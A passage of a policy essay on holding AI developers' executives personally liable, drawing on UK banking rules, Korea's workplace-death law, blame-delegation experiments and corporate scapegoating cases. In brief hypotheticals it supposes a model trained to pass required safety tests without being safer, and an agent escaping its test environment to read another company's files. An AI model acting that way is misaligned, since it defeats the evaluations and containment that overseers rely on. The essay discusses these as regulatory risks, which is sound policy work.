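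The regulators could make the first changes under their existing powers. Most of those in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) took effect on 24 April and covered matters such as criminal record checks, references and temporary appointments. Larger changes need an act of Parliament. The government put them in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

On 22 October 2026 the regulators opened consultations on ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA expects its proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Insurers at Lloyd's of London want the changes sooner (Recamara, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, 2026).

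The regulators would also let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that this could let unsuitable people in. The risk seems real but fairly small if approval mostly worked by discouraging weak candidates. The PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and firms withdrew 98, but the PRA had never formally rejected anyone by then.

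The government mostly wants to remove paperwork, much of it about people below the top, and these reforms don't imply that personal sanctions failed. Managers whom firms appoint by notification would have the same responsibilities and face the same penalties as everyone else. Firms had an interest in telling the Treasury that the paperwork achieved little, just as they'd had in telling the PRA that the regime was working. A frontier developer might need to name only a dozen people, so it would have little need for certification on this scale.

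### Prison for Korean chief executives

South Korea went further than Britain in January 2021, when its parliament passed the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which threatened chief executives with prison for deaths at work. The country had at one point topped the OECD's rankings for fatal industrial accidents for 23 years in a row, according to Blue Roof Politics' *significant increase in penalty for industrial disasters*.

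Under the act, the person responsible for managing a business must set up and run a system to keep workers safe, with enough staff and money. If a worker dies because that person neglected this duty, they face at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). The company may also have to pay a fine and damages of up to five times the harm.

The act took effect on 27 January 2022, according to *Initial decisions on the Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (Hwang 2024). Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees had until January 2024 to comply, and those with fewer than five are exempt. The delay made the law's effect easier to measure, because for two years the law covered large workplaces but not small ones.

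The Ministry of Employment and Labor counts deaths in accidents that it investigates for possible safety violations. It groups construction sites by project value instead of number of employees.

| Year | Deaths at larger workplaces (covered from 2022) | Deaths at smaller workplaces (mostly covered from 2024) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 | 683 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 | 644 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 | 598 |
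| 2024 | 250 | 339 | 589 |

Total deaths fell by 14% between 2021 and 2024, but the entire fall was at smaller workplaces, and most of it came before the act covered them. At larger workplaces, where chief executives had risked prison since 2022, deaths hardly changed. In the first nine months of 2025, the ministry counted 457 deaths overall, 14 more than in the same months of 2024.

The table suggests that the act did not have a large effect, although the comparison is rough. A single fire at the battery maker Aricell killed 23 people in June 2024, and without it the figure for larger workplaces would have been 227, or 8% below 2021. Large companies had a year's warning and may have improved before the act took effect, and small ones may have prepared before it covered them in 2024. The table also counts deaths, not deaths per worker, so a slowdown in construction could explain part of the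 fall at small sites. These problems could easily hide an effect of 5% or 10%, but not one of 50%.

Before the vote, the Korea Economic Research Institute, which is close to the country's big companies, argued that Korean penalties were already harsher than those in other major economies and that the benefit of raising them was uncertain (reported in Lee, *South Korea's Punishment of Companies for Industrial Accidents Among the Highest*). The institute had an interest in the outcome, but so far the figures fit its prediction better than they fit the hopes of the act's supporters.

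One reason may be that few executives have gone to prison. In April 2023 a court gave the head of a small building contractor, Onyu Partners, a suspended sentence in the first judgment under the act. The head of Hankook Steel, a mid-sized manufacturer, got a year in prison later that month, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in December. The National Assembly's research service reported in August 2025 that judges had suspended about 86% of prison sentences under the act, compared with 37% in criminal cases generally, and that investigators were still working on nearly three quarters of the cases. In September 2025 a court sentenced the chief executive of Aricell to 15 years, the heaviest sentence at first instance.

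In the early years, courts mostly convicted executives who ran small and medium-sized companies. At a company with 60 employees, the owner often decides personally whether to replace a broken guard on a machine. At a conglomerate, several layers of managers and a safety department separate the chief executive from such decisions, and the company has a good law firm. Prosecutors therefore have a much harder time proving that the chief executive neglected a duty.

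### The dispute over safety chiefs

Large Korean companies can also argue that the chief executive was not the responsible person. While the Serious Accident Punishment Act was going through parliament, legislators settled on wording that covers the person who represents and runs the business "or" someone of equivalent standing who is in charge of safety (Park, *Final Stage of Serious Accident Punishment Act, CEO Prison Sentence Confirmed*). Critics saw the "or" as a way for chief executives to escape responsibility, and some called the bill a "murder aiding law" (Park, *Most Provisions of the Serious Accident Punishment Act Agreed Upon*).

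Many large companies then appointed a chief safety officer. The government says this appointment alone does not protect the chief executive. The safety officer counts as the responsible person only if they have the final say on safety, including its budget and staff. That test is sensible, but prosecutors may find it hard to apply, because the company's lawyers write the job description and can give the officer more authority on paper than in practice.

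In 2023, after a fatal explosion at an S-Oil refinery, prosecutors in Ulsan did not charge the chief executive because they accepted that the safety chief had full authority over safety. They did not charge the safety chief either, having found no breach of the duties. By contrast, after a quarry collapse killed three workers at Sampyo, prosecutors that year went above the company's chief executive and charged the chairman of the whole group, on the theory that the chairman was really in control. To convict a chairman in such a case, prosecutors have to prove that the chairman had power over safety even though the title did not mention it.

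If the threat of prison led S-Oil and other companies to give a safety chief a budget, staff and the right to stop production, workers may be safer, even though the chief executive also faces less risk of prison. The appointment does harm when the safety chief is liable but someone else controls the budget. An AI law could reduce this problem by holding the chief executive responsible for whether the safety chief had real authority, and the safety chief responsible for how they used it.

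### Punishment compared with inspection

Each of these cases involves one law in one country. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) looked for a general pattern using a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. They sorted 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of several treatments.

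Among the approaches that authorities used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result depended on the type of study and measure. Laws and punishment had no significant effect alone. Combinations had the most consistent deterrent effect, so Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend mixing several kinds of intervention. They compare this to responsive regulation, in which an inspector starts with advice and warnings and moves to harsher measures only if a company does not cooperate.

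A statistically insignificant result doesn't mean that punishment has no effect. Authorities tend to punish the worst companies, which are also the most likely to offend again, so a study that only compares punished companies with others can make punishment look useless even when it works. Few statistical methods remove this bias completely. The bias also affects studies of inspections, because inspectors visit bad companies more often, yet inspections showed better results than punishment.

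The reliability of the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues is debatable. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in it. The initiative has high confidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and much longer review by largely the same team, whose search for studies ended in summer 2012. Neither review could include the British regime or the Korean act, which came later. In *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), Braithwaite praised the 2016 review as diligent and thought it had found surprisingly many useful studies, though most had limits. Braithwaite is the best-known advocate of responsive regulation, and so had reason to like the result.

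Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority describes its senior managers regime as mainly a tool for supervisors, who ask which senior manager will fix a problem and record the name. They rarely need to punish anyone, partly because managers know that punishment is possible. If banks did become better run, this routine questioning probably contributed more than the few fines did.

### Few companies and no accident record

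The banker study should apply to AI better than the rest of this evidence, because its result depends on people being more careful with risks that could lose them a large share of what they have. Threatening a founder worth $5 billion with a comparable loss would take prison, a ban, or a fine far above the Korean act's maximum of 1 billion won.

The bankers and the Korean factory owners also knew roughly what counted as careless, because lenders had long experience of bad loans and engineers know how to guard a machine. Standards for frontier models are still loose, so an executive who could face prison may sensibly follow other companies' practices and document this thoroughly. That makes a conviction less likely but may not make the model safer.

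The accounting evidence suggests that personal sanctions could lead AI developers to change how they take risks without reducing the risk. Suppose a law punishes executives for releasing a model that fails a required set of tests. A developer under pressure could train the model to do well on those tests, or use a riskier model only inside the company, where the release rule does not apply. Both responses would resemble the shift from publishing misleading accounts to cancelling research. If test scores improved, a regulator would still need to check whether the risk had gone down or just moved.

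It will also be very difficult to measure whether an AI law works. If 20 frontier developers each had a 5% chance of a serious incident in any year, there would be one incident a year on average. If a law introducing personal sanctions then halved that rate, which would be a large improvement, we would expect ten incidents in the ten years before the law and five in the ten years after. Random variation in such small numbers is so large that a standard statistical test would detect the improvement only about one time in five.

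The effect of Korea's act is still open to dispute, even though there were more than 600 deaths a year to count and the act exempted half the economy for two years, which allowed a comparison. The same test would not work for a disaster that might happen once in 50 years.

A comparison between countries won't help much either. Nearly all the leading developers sell in both Europe and the United States, so a European law that changed how their executives behave would change it everywhere, leaving no unaffected companies to compare them with. Researchers could count smaller, more frequent events, such as skipped evaluations, unanswered warnings from safety staff or agents that escape from test environments. These counts are useful only if they predict serious harm, which nobody can check without a long record of serious harm.

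The small number of AI developers makes inspection easier. Korea's labour inspectors could never watch every building site, but a regulator with 100 competent staff could assign five to each of 20 developers. These inspectors could read the risk officer's memos before a release instead of after an accident. Given the evidence in the deterrence review, a legislature that could choose only one would do better to fund inspectors than to introduce prison sentences.

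## Do named duties push blame down to middle managers?

A developer's chief executive and a few other leaders usually set the budget and the release date. They also approve the document that assigns each risk to somebody, and they can assign a risk to a person who controls neither the budget nor the date. Inspectors can then hold the wrong person responsible, even if they read every memo.

Suppose a chief executive has promised investors a launch on 1 June. The developer's safety framework makes an evaluation manager responsible for checking that the new model cannot escape its test environment. The manager asks for six weeks and 500 chips but gets three weeks and 200 chips. If the model escapes in July, investigators will find the manager named in the framework, and the chief executive can truthfully tell them that containment was the manager's job.

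The Code of Practice leaves some room for pushing blame down, because executives may assign parts of their risk duties to operational managers. Under personal sanctions, those managers could lose savings or liberty as well as their jobs. The founder in the earlier example, who could easily absorb a $1 million fine, could also afford to pay someone else to take on the duty that carries the sanctions.

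### Unfair punishment and missing punishment

Scapegoating means punishing a person for a failure that others with more power caused or could have prevented. The word covers two situations that need different remedies.

Any punishment is unfair to an evaluation manager who did everything that three weeks allowed and warned that it wasn't enough. But a manager who signed off tests that never took place should be punished, even though the deadline was impossible. The injustice in that case is that the chief executive goes unpunished, and letting the manager off as well would only mean that nobody is punished.

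People who call a junior employee a scapegoat often mean only that someone senior deserved punishment too. That may be a reason to pursue the senior person, but it doesn't clear the junior one.

### Experiments on delegated blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, the economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people who delegate a harmful decision escape blame for it. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide in each group and each point worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and player B and 1 point to each of two recipients. A could also pass the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the recipients could spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players, in any combination.

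The deductions serve as a measure of blame. When A chose the unfair split, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating cut A's punishment by about 70%.

Many players in A's position seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when recipients could not punish, but 56% did when they could. Delegating also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and recipients continued to spare them.

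In another version, A could let a die roll decide. When the roll produced the unfair split, recipients took 2.98 points from A, more than twice as much as when a person had chosen it. If this carries over to companies, an AI developer would gain less by blaming an unpredictable model than by blaming a manager.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula for how much responsibility each person bears. Let q be the probability of harm before anyone acts, and r the probability once A has delegated. If the harm then happens, and delegating made it more likely, the shares are

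A's share = (r − q)/(1 − q), and B's share = (1 − r)/(1 − q).

The formula assigns each person responsibility in proportion to how much their own decision raised the probability of harm. In the main experiment, the probability of an unfair split was about 0.39 if the delegator chose and 0.40 if someone else did, so the delegator's share of responsibility was only about 2%. The two probabilities were close because some people in the delegator's position would have chosen the unfair split themselves. The formula predicted punishments better than other measures based on outcomes or intentions, although recipients still directed about a quarter of the punishment at the delegator.

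The formula gives a very different result for the rushed launch. Suppose the chance of a careless release starts at 10%, and the chief executive's deadline and budget raise it to 70%. The manager then gives in and signs, which raises it to 100%. The chief executive is responsible for 60 of the 90 added percentage points, or 67%, and the manager for the other 30, or 33%. An investigator who looked only at the signature would miss the chief executive's share.

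B could always have chosen the fair split, but in the worst cases the manager has no safe option. Oexl and Zachary Grossman studied this situation in an experiment with 236 participants in California, reported in Oexl's thesis chapter *Shifting the Blame when Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*. The players divided $20. The fair split gave everyone $5, and the unfair ones gave $9 each to the decision-maker and the intermediary, $2 to one recipient and nothing to the other. If the decision-maker delegated, the intermediary could choose only which recipient got nothing.

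Recipients took $2.58 from a decision-maker who chose an unfair split directly and $1.92 from one who delegated. Delegation raised their average deduction from the intermediary from $0.95 to $1.72, even though the intermediary could not have prevented the unfair outcome. When the intermediary only pressed a button that made a computer choose, the deduction hardly rose, from $1.06 to $1.20. Making a choice, even a meaningless one, was apparently enough to attract blame. An evaluation manager who may decide which tests to drop, but not whether to drop any, is in a similar position.

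The effect was weaker than in Zurich, since recipients still took slightly more from the decision-maker than from the powerless intermediary. Delegation can also backfire. In the experiment in *Shifting Blame?*, decision-makers could have a spokesperson announce an unfair decision. Recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when blame could be shifted, apparently because the spokesperson's expressions of regret looked like an attempt to shift it. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* also objects that an unequal split of money is only an indirect measure of immoral behaviour.

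A bigger difference from real companies is that the recipients knew exactly who had delegated and what each player could have done. Regulators have to work this out from the company's own records, so blame could shift further than it did in the laboratory. But a regulator also has months to investigate and can demand the chief executive's emails. The experiments are good evidence that people first blame whoever made the last decision, but they can't show whether a careful investigation corrects that reaction.

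### Who faces charges when companies settle

American prosecutors often settle with a company instead of putting it on trial. The company admits wrongdoing, pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop or never file the charges. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, Garrett (2015) collected 306 such agreements from 2001 to 2014. In 202 of them, about two thirds, prosecutors charged no officer or employee with a related crime.

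In the other 104 cases, prosecutors charged 414 people, mostly middle managers. About 30% of those charged were chief executives (26), chief financial officers (28), presidents (13) or vice-presidents (59).

The figures support the worry about middle managers less than they first appear to, because a company has one chief executive and may have hundreds of middle managers. Prosecutors charged about 8.5% of the chief executives at the 306 companies. If each company had 100 middle managers, prosecutors charged less than 1% of them. Charging 8.5% of chief executives might still be too few if chief executives usually created the pressure to break the law, but a count of job titles can't show whether they did.

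Only 128 of the 308 people convicted were sentenced to jail. About 15% of the cases failed, which Garrett considers far more than is typical for white-collar prosecutions. He attributes much of the difficulty to proving what individuals in a complex organisation intended. His title refers mainly to the company, which is punished while the culprits go free. But he also recognises the opposite danger, that the senior people who negotiate the settlement may offer up their subordinates to prosecutors, who rely on the company's own investigation to identify suspects.

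### Volkswagen's engineers

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution properly only during the test. When the company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that supervisors in engine development had asked for the software around 2006 because their new engine could not meet American limits. When some engineers objected, a more senior manager told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

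In October 2015 the head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were behind the cheating. American courts later sent two people to prison: James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, for 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had helped hide it from regulators, for seven years.

Both men had knowingly deceived regulators and pleaded guilty, so their punishment was not unfair in itself. US prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Winterkorn denies wrongdoing. His trial in Germany opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks because of his health.

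In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers. The former head of diesel development got four and a half years in prison, while the former development chief of the Volkswagen brand, who had ranked higher, got a suspended sentence of 15 months. Another trial, of six former executives and employees, opened there on 24 November 2026. *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) describes it as the final one. Brahmann (2026), in *VW-Dieselskandal*, observed that month that the question of responsibility was still open, more than eleven years after the fraud came to light.

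### Boeing's technical pilot

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The case concerned MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. The settlement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA over pilot training.

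Forkner had not designed MCAS or decided to extend it to low-speed flight. Boeing's leaders wanted airlines to be able to switch to the new aircraft without simulator training for pilots, and the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it. At trial, Forkner's lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

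Prosecutors had some evidence against Forkner. In November 2016 he told a colleague that MCAS was activating at low speed in the simulator and that he had unknowingly misled the regulator. Two months later he asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The jury's verdict means prosecutors did not prove fraud, but he may still have made a serious mistake.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019. In 2022, without admitting the claims, he paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $1 million to settle allegations that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. The chief executive was therefore personally sanctioned, but for statements made after the first crash, not for how Boeing had developed the aircraft. No court has found that Muilenburg told Forkner to deceive anyone. Of the four cases here, this one comes closest to scapegoating,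 because prosecutors tried to imprison Forkner, a mid-level employee, over a training policy that his superiors wanted.

### The safety operator in Uber's self-driving car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing causes.

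Uber's managers had removed protections before the crash. They had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking during autonomous driving because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. In autumn 2017 they also cut the crew from two people to one so that they could run more cars. They had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the videos, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. It made the head of operations responsible for safety, though NTSB investigators found that he had no experience of safety management.

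Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation. But the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, found no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors charged only the backup driver, Vasquez, who faced a count of negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

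*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) begins with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having limited control over it, and this protects the system and the people who built it.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control panel had no direct gauge for the water level, and managers had put up with faulty filters for weeks, yet early news reports mostly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects only to treating their mistakes in isolation.

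The same caution applies to Vasquez. Her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging program and that a television show was playing on another phone. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her place could reasonably be expected to react instantly. But the NTSB found that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking. Her duty was simple and she could have performed it, so some punishment was defensible. It is harder to explain why nobody was held responsible for leaving one person to do a monotonous job that, as the investigators pointed out, humans do very badly.

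AI companies could easily create more jobs like this. If agents run thousands of tests overnight and a manager has an hour to approve the results, the manager's signature adds little safety but gives investigators an obvious person to blame.

### TSB's chief information officer

Of the four cases, only the fine on Carlos Abarca for TSB's failed computer migration, described earlier, involved a law that matched a named duty to a personal sanction. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's supervision of SABIS, its main supplier, which depended on 85 other companies.

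Abarca had real authority. He sat on the bank's executive committee, chaired the committee that ran the migration and played a large part in postponing it from the original date of November 2017. On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the new date, SABIS sent him a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some of the assurances behind the letter described work that was expected rather than completed, and some tests were unfinished. Abarca told the board in writing that the bank could rely on the letter, which was not in the board's papers. He had not found out whether SABIS had properly checked its own suppliers' assurances.

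Other people had created much of the pressure. TSB's Spanish parent company, Sabadell, originally aimed to finish the migration by the end of 2017. Sabadell also owned SABIS, the supplier Abarca was supervising. TSB's board approved the revised timetable. An independent review, which TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May, later criticised the directors for not questioning the timetable enough. The chief executive left in September 2018, and regulators announced no fine against him.

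Still, Abarca could have demanded better evidence or told the board what the letter lacked, and either step was well within his job. His fine seems deserved. It is unclear whether anyone above him should also have been fined, since the board had set up extensive checks and hired outside consultants, who produced more than 40 reports.

| Case | Who created the pressure | Who faced a personal sanction | Main fact against a scapegoating reading |
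|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Supervisors and senior managers in engine development | An engineer and managers; charges against the chief executive | The engineer and the manager imprisoned in the United States admitted deceiving regulators |
| Boeing | Leaders who wanted to avoid simulator training | The chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted; later the chief executive | The pilot had noticed the change and still asked the FAA to omit MCAS from the manual |
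| Uber | Managers who removed the second operator and disabled the braking system | The safety operator | She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down |
| TSB | The parent company and the board | The chief information officer | He ran the migration and had the authority to demand better evidence |

### How naming people in advance can protect subordinates

Only TSB had filed a statement with its regulator, before anything went wrong, showing which executive was responsible. Its case was also the one where the punishment best matched the person's authority. One example proves little, but there are good reasons to expect the two to be connected.

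A company does not know in advance which risk will cause trouble, so it needs somebody competent to manage each one. Once something has gone wrong, its leaders may want a culprit whose punishment does them little harm. Volkswagen's American chief could blame a couple of software engineers partly because Congress had no document showing who was responsible for emissions. Blaming them would have been much less convincing if the company had told regulators in 2006 that its head of development was responsible.

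Early naming also gives the named person some bargaining power. An evaluation manager who learns in January that they will be responsible for containment can ask for more chips, record any refusal in writing or turn the duty down, but someone the company picks in August can't do any of this.

The protection fails if leaders can already see where the danger is. A chief executive who plans a rushed launch knows that containment is the duty to avoid, and can assign it to someone else. Naming somebody also achieves little if no investigator acts on it. Uber had given the safety manager's duty to its head of operations, but this did not help Vasquez.

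A law could partly address this problem by limiting who can hold duties that carry personal sanctions. The British duty of responsibility already applies only to senior managers, and an AI law might restrict such duties to people who report directly to the chief executive or the board. But a developer could respond by promoting the evaluation manager to vice-president while still giving them only three weeks and 200 chips, so the law would also have to consider what the person controls.

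### Making the chief executive responsible by default

The law could hold the chief executive responsible for every risk duty that the company has not validly given to another senior manager. Any gap in the allocation would then count against the chief executive, who is best able to close it. In the rushed launch, the evaluation manager would be too junior to hold the duty, so it would return to the chief executive.

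The obvious way around this rule is to appoint a different chief executive. A founder could become "chief scientist", keep a majority of the votes and hire a chief executive who follows the founder's instructions. A developer could also make a small European subsidiary the official provider of its models, which would make a local manager with no influence over releases answerable to the Commission. Lawmakers could respond by borrowing the concept of a *shadow director* from British company law, which means someone whose instructions the directors usually follow. Prosecutors would then need evidence of who really gave the orders, as in Korea's Sampyo case.

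A default rule could also be too harsh on honest chief executives, who cannot check every test at a company with thousands of staff. The reasonable-steps standard reduces this danger, but it gives less honest chief executives another way to escape blame, by collecting reassuring reports and avoiding asking questions.

### Duties that nobody can delegate

Another option is to let executives delegate work but not responsibility for it. Under TSB's responsibilities map, each executive was accountable for their part of the migration "even where delegation has been made" to a subordinate. For an AI developer, it would be enough to apply this rule to approving a release, setting the safety budget and overruling a written warning. These decisions put the evaluation manager in an impossible position, and the chief executive usually makes them anyway.

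A company could evade this rule by arranging for no single person to make the decision. It might release a model to 1% of its users, then 5%, then everyone, with a different manager approving each step. Or it might give the decision to a committee that keeps no record of votes. To prevent this, the law would have to treat any increase in access beyond a set limit as a release, and make the committee's chair responsible if the minutes don't show who decided.

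Signing can also become a formality. The 972-page memorandum recommending that TSB go ahead included signed statements from the executives that their parts of the business were ready. The statements were identical except for an extra paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's. An AI executive who signs a similar bundle accepts responsibility on paper but may understand very little of what it contains. A two-page statement of the main unresolved risks, in the executive's own words, would be harder to sign without thinking, although lawyers would probably end up drafting that too.

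### Matching authority and budget to the duty

A law could recognise a named duty only if its holder controls what the job requires. For containment, that would include enough staff and computing power, and the right to stop a release. Korea's government already applies a similar test to safety chiefs. If the developer's manager lacked that control, responsibility would stay with the executive who set the budget.

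This remedy addresses the original worry most directly, but companies can satisfy it on paper without changing much in practice. A company's framework may give its safety chief the right to stop a release, while everyone there knows that the last person who used that right lost their job. A company might also give the safety chief a large computing budget but let the product team use the chips first whenever they are scarce.

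Regulators would learn more from a duty holder's record than from the job description. They could check how often the duty holder asked for more time or resources, how often those requests succeeded, and what happened to the person afterwards. Abarca's part in the first postponement is good evidence of this kind, although the plan he then worked to quickly fell behind schedule. A company could stage a few harmless delays to improve its record, but faking several years of them would be harder.

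### Protecting staff who raised the alarm

The law could also exempt an employee from personal sanctions for harm if they had warned somebody with the power to act about the danger in writing. The evaluation manager would be safe after reporting that three weeks were too short, and the chief executive could no longer claim ignorance.

Employees could abuse this by sending warnings about everything, so that one is bound to match whatever goes wrong. The protection should therefore cover only warnings about a specific danger that the employee had good reason to take seriously. It also shouldn't excuse people who go on to deceive others. The Volkswagen engineers who objected to the software and then helped to build it would still have been guilty.

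Leaders could evade the rule by insisting on discussing safety only by telephone, or by routing every concern through a lawyer and claiming that it is confidential. An employee could get around this by sending the warning directly to the board's risk committee or the regulator, provided the law protected them from dismissal. After the fatal crash, Uber let any employee in its self-driving division ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. But management still decides whether to stop, so the right to ask protects the employee from blame only if somebody records the request and the answer.

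## What do personal sanctions do to incident reporting and recruitment?

Opponents of personal sanctions fear that managers will keep quiet about incidents and that capable people will refuse jobs that expose them to sanctions. A manager who discovers a failure in their own area has more reason to hide it than an employee who warns about somebody else's decision, and personal sanctions strengthen that reason.

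### Why companies may avoid looking for problems

The reporting problem also exists when only the company is fined. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) points out that monitoring staff deters some employees from breaking the law, but also uncovers more of the breaches that still happen, and the authorities can use those findings against the company. The paper argues that if the second effect is larger, a larger fine can lead the company to monitor less.

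Suppose the fine is $10 million per breach. Without monitoring, staff commit ten breaches a year and the authorities learn of 20% of them, so the company expects to pay $20 million a year in fines. With monitoring, staff commit eight, but the authorities learn of 40% because monitoring creates records and witnesses. The company then expects to pay $32 million in fines, plus the cost of the monitoring. Doubling the fine would double the $12 million difference in expected fines.

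This doesn't apply to every kind of internal control. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make a breach harder without affecting the chance of detection, from policing measures, which raise that chance. A corporate fine encourages an AI developer to cut off a test agent's internet access, because doing so reduces incidents and creates no new evidence. Paying someone to read the agent's logs is different, because that person may find evidence of a breach.

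The usual remedy is a lower fine for companies that monitor and report. In the example, the fine would have to be below $6.25 million for a company that monitors, or above $16 million for one that doesn't, before counting the cost of monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties with reductions, but a company that did everything asked of it would still pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. They criticise American states that protected companies' environmental audits too generously, some by giving full immunity for violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected. A company that pays nothing for the harm it causes has too little reason to cut back on the activity that causes it.

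Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission set a fine well below the maximum, so the Commission could reduce the fine for a company that reports its own breach, but the article doesn't guarantee a reduction. The developer in the earlier example has a 30% chance of paying the maximum fine of $1.5 billion if it hides its breach, an average of $450 million. If reporting made a fine certain, the developer would save money by reporting only if the Commission cut the fine by more than 70%. If the Commission could impose a second fine of the same size for the concealment, hiding the breach would cost $900 million on average, and a cut of just over 40% would be enough.

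### When a manager does better by staying silent

The same reasoning applies to a person. Let R be what a manager expects to lose by reporting an incident, C what they lose if it comes out after they hid it, and q the probability that it comes out. Leaving aside conscience, the manager does better by staying silent if

qC < R.

Suppose an agent escapes its test environment for an hour and reads files on another company's server, and the containment manager finds this in the logs. If the manager reports it, they face a 40% chance of a $100,000 fine and are certain to lose a $60,000 bonus, so R, the average loss from reporting, is $100,000. If the manager deletes the logs, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out, which would cost them both the $100,000 and the bonus, for an average loss of $32,000. Deleting the logs therefore saves the manager $68,000 on average.

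If the legislature doubles the fine for the incident, a manager saves $88,000 by staying silent. A harsher penalty for the failure makes hiding it more attractive, because a manager who reports it is more likely to pay than one who hides it. A penalty for concealment encourages reporting instead. Under the original fine, reporting becomes the better choice once the total loss after concealment exceeds $500,000. If the law also spares managers who report honestly from the fine, that threshold falls to $300,000.

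The number of people who know also matters. If ten colleagues know about the escape and each has an independent 5% chance of telling an outsider, the probability of discovery is about 40%, and a loss of $250,000 would be enough even without an exemption from the fine. Large incidents are therefore hard to hide. Reports of near misses that two or three people noticed are most at risk, and a regulator needs these badly because serious AI accidents are rare. Current AI laws place the duty to report on the company, which can report only what its staff tell it.

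### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

The closest real test is in cybersecurity. A chief information security officer (CISO) has much the same job as an AI safety lead. Both try to prevent rare incidents, depend on other executives for money, and are among the first to know when something goes wrong.

Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company's 2014 data breach. He testified to the FTC about Uber's security. In late 2016, hackers broke into Uber's systems by a very similar route and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

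According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through a programme that rewards outside researchers for finding security flaws. In return the hackers signed an agreement that presented the theft as research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive found out, fired him and disclosed the breach.

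In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known serious crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating*. The appeal court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his last appeal on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

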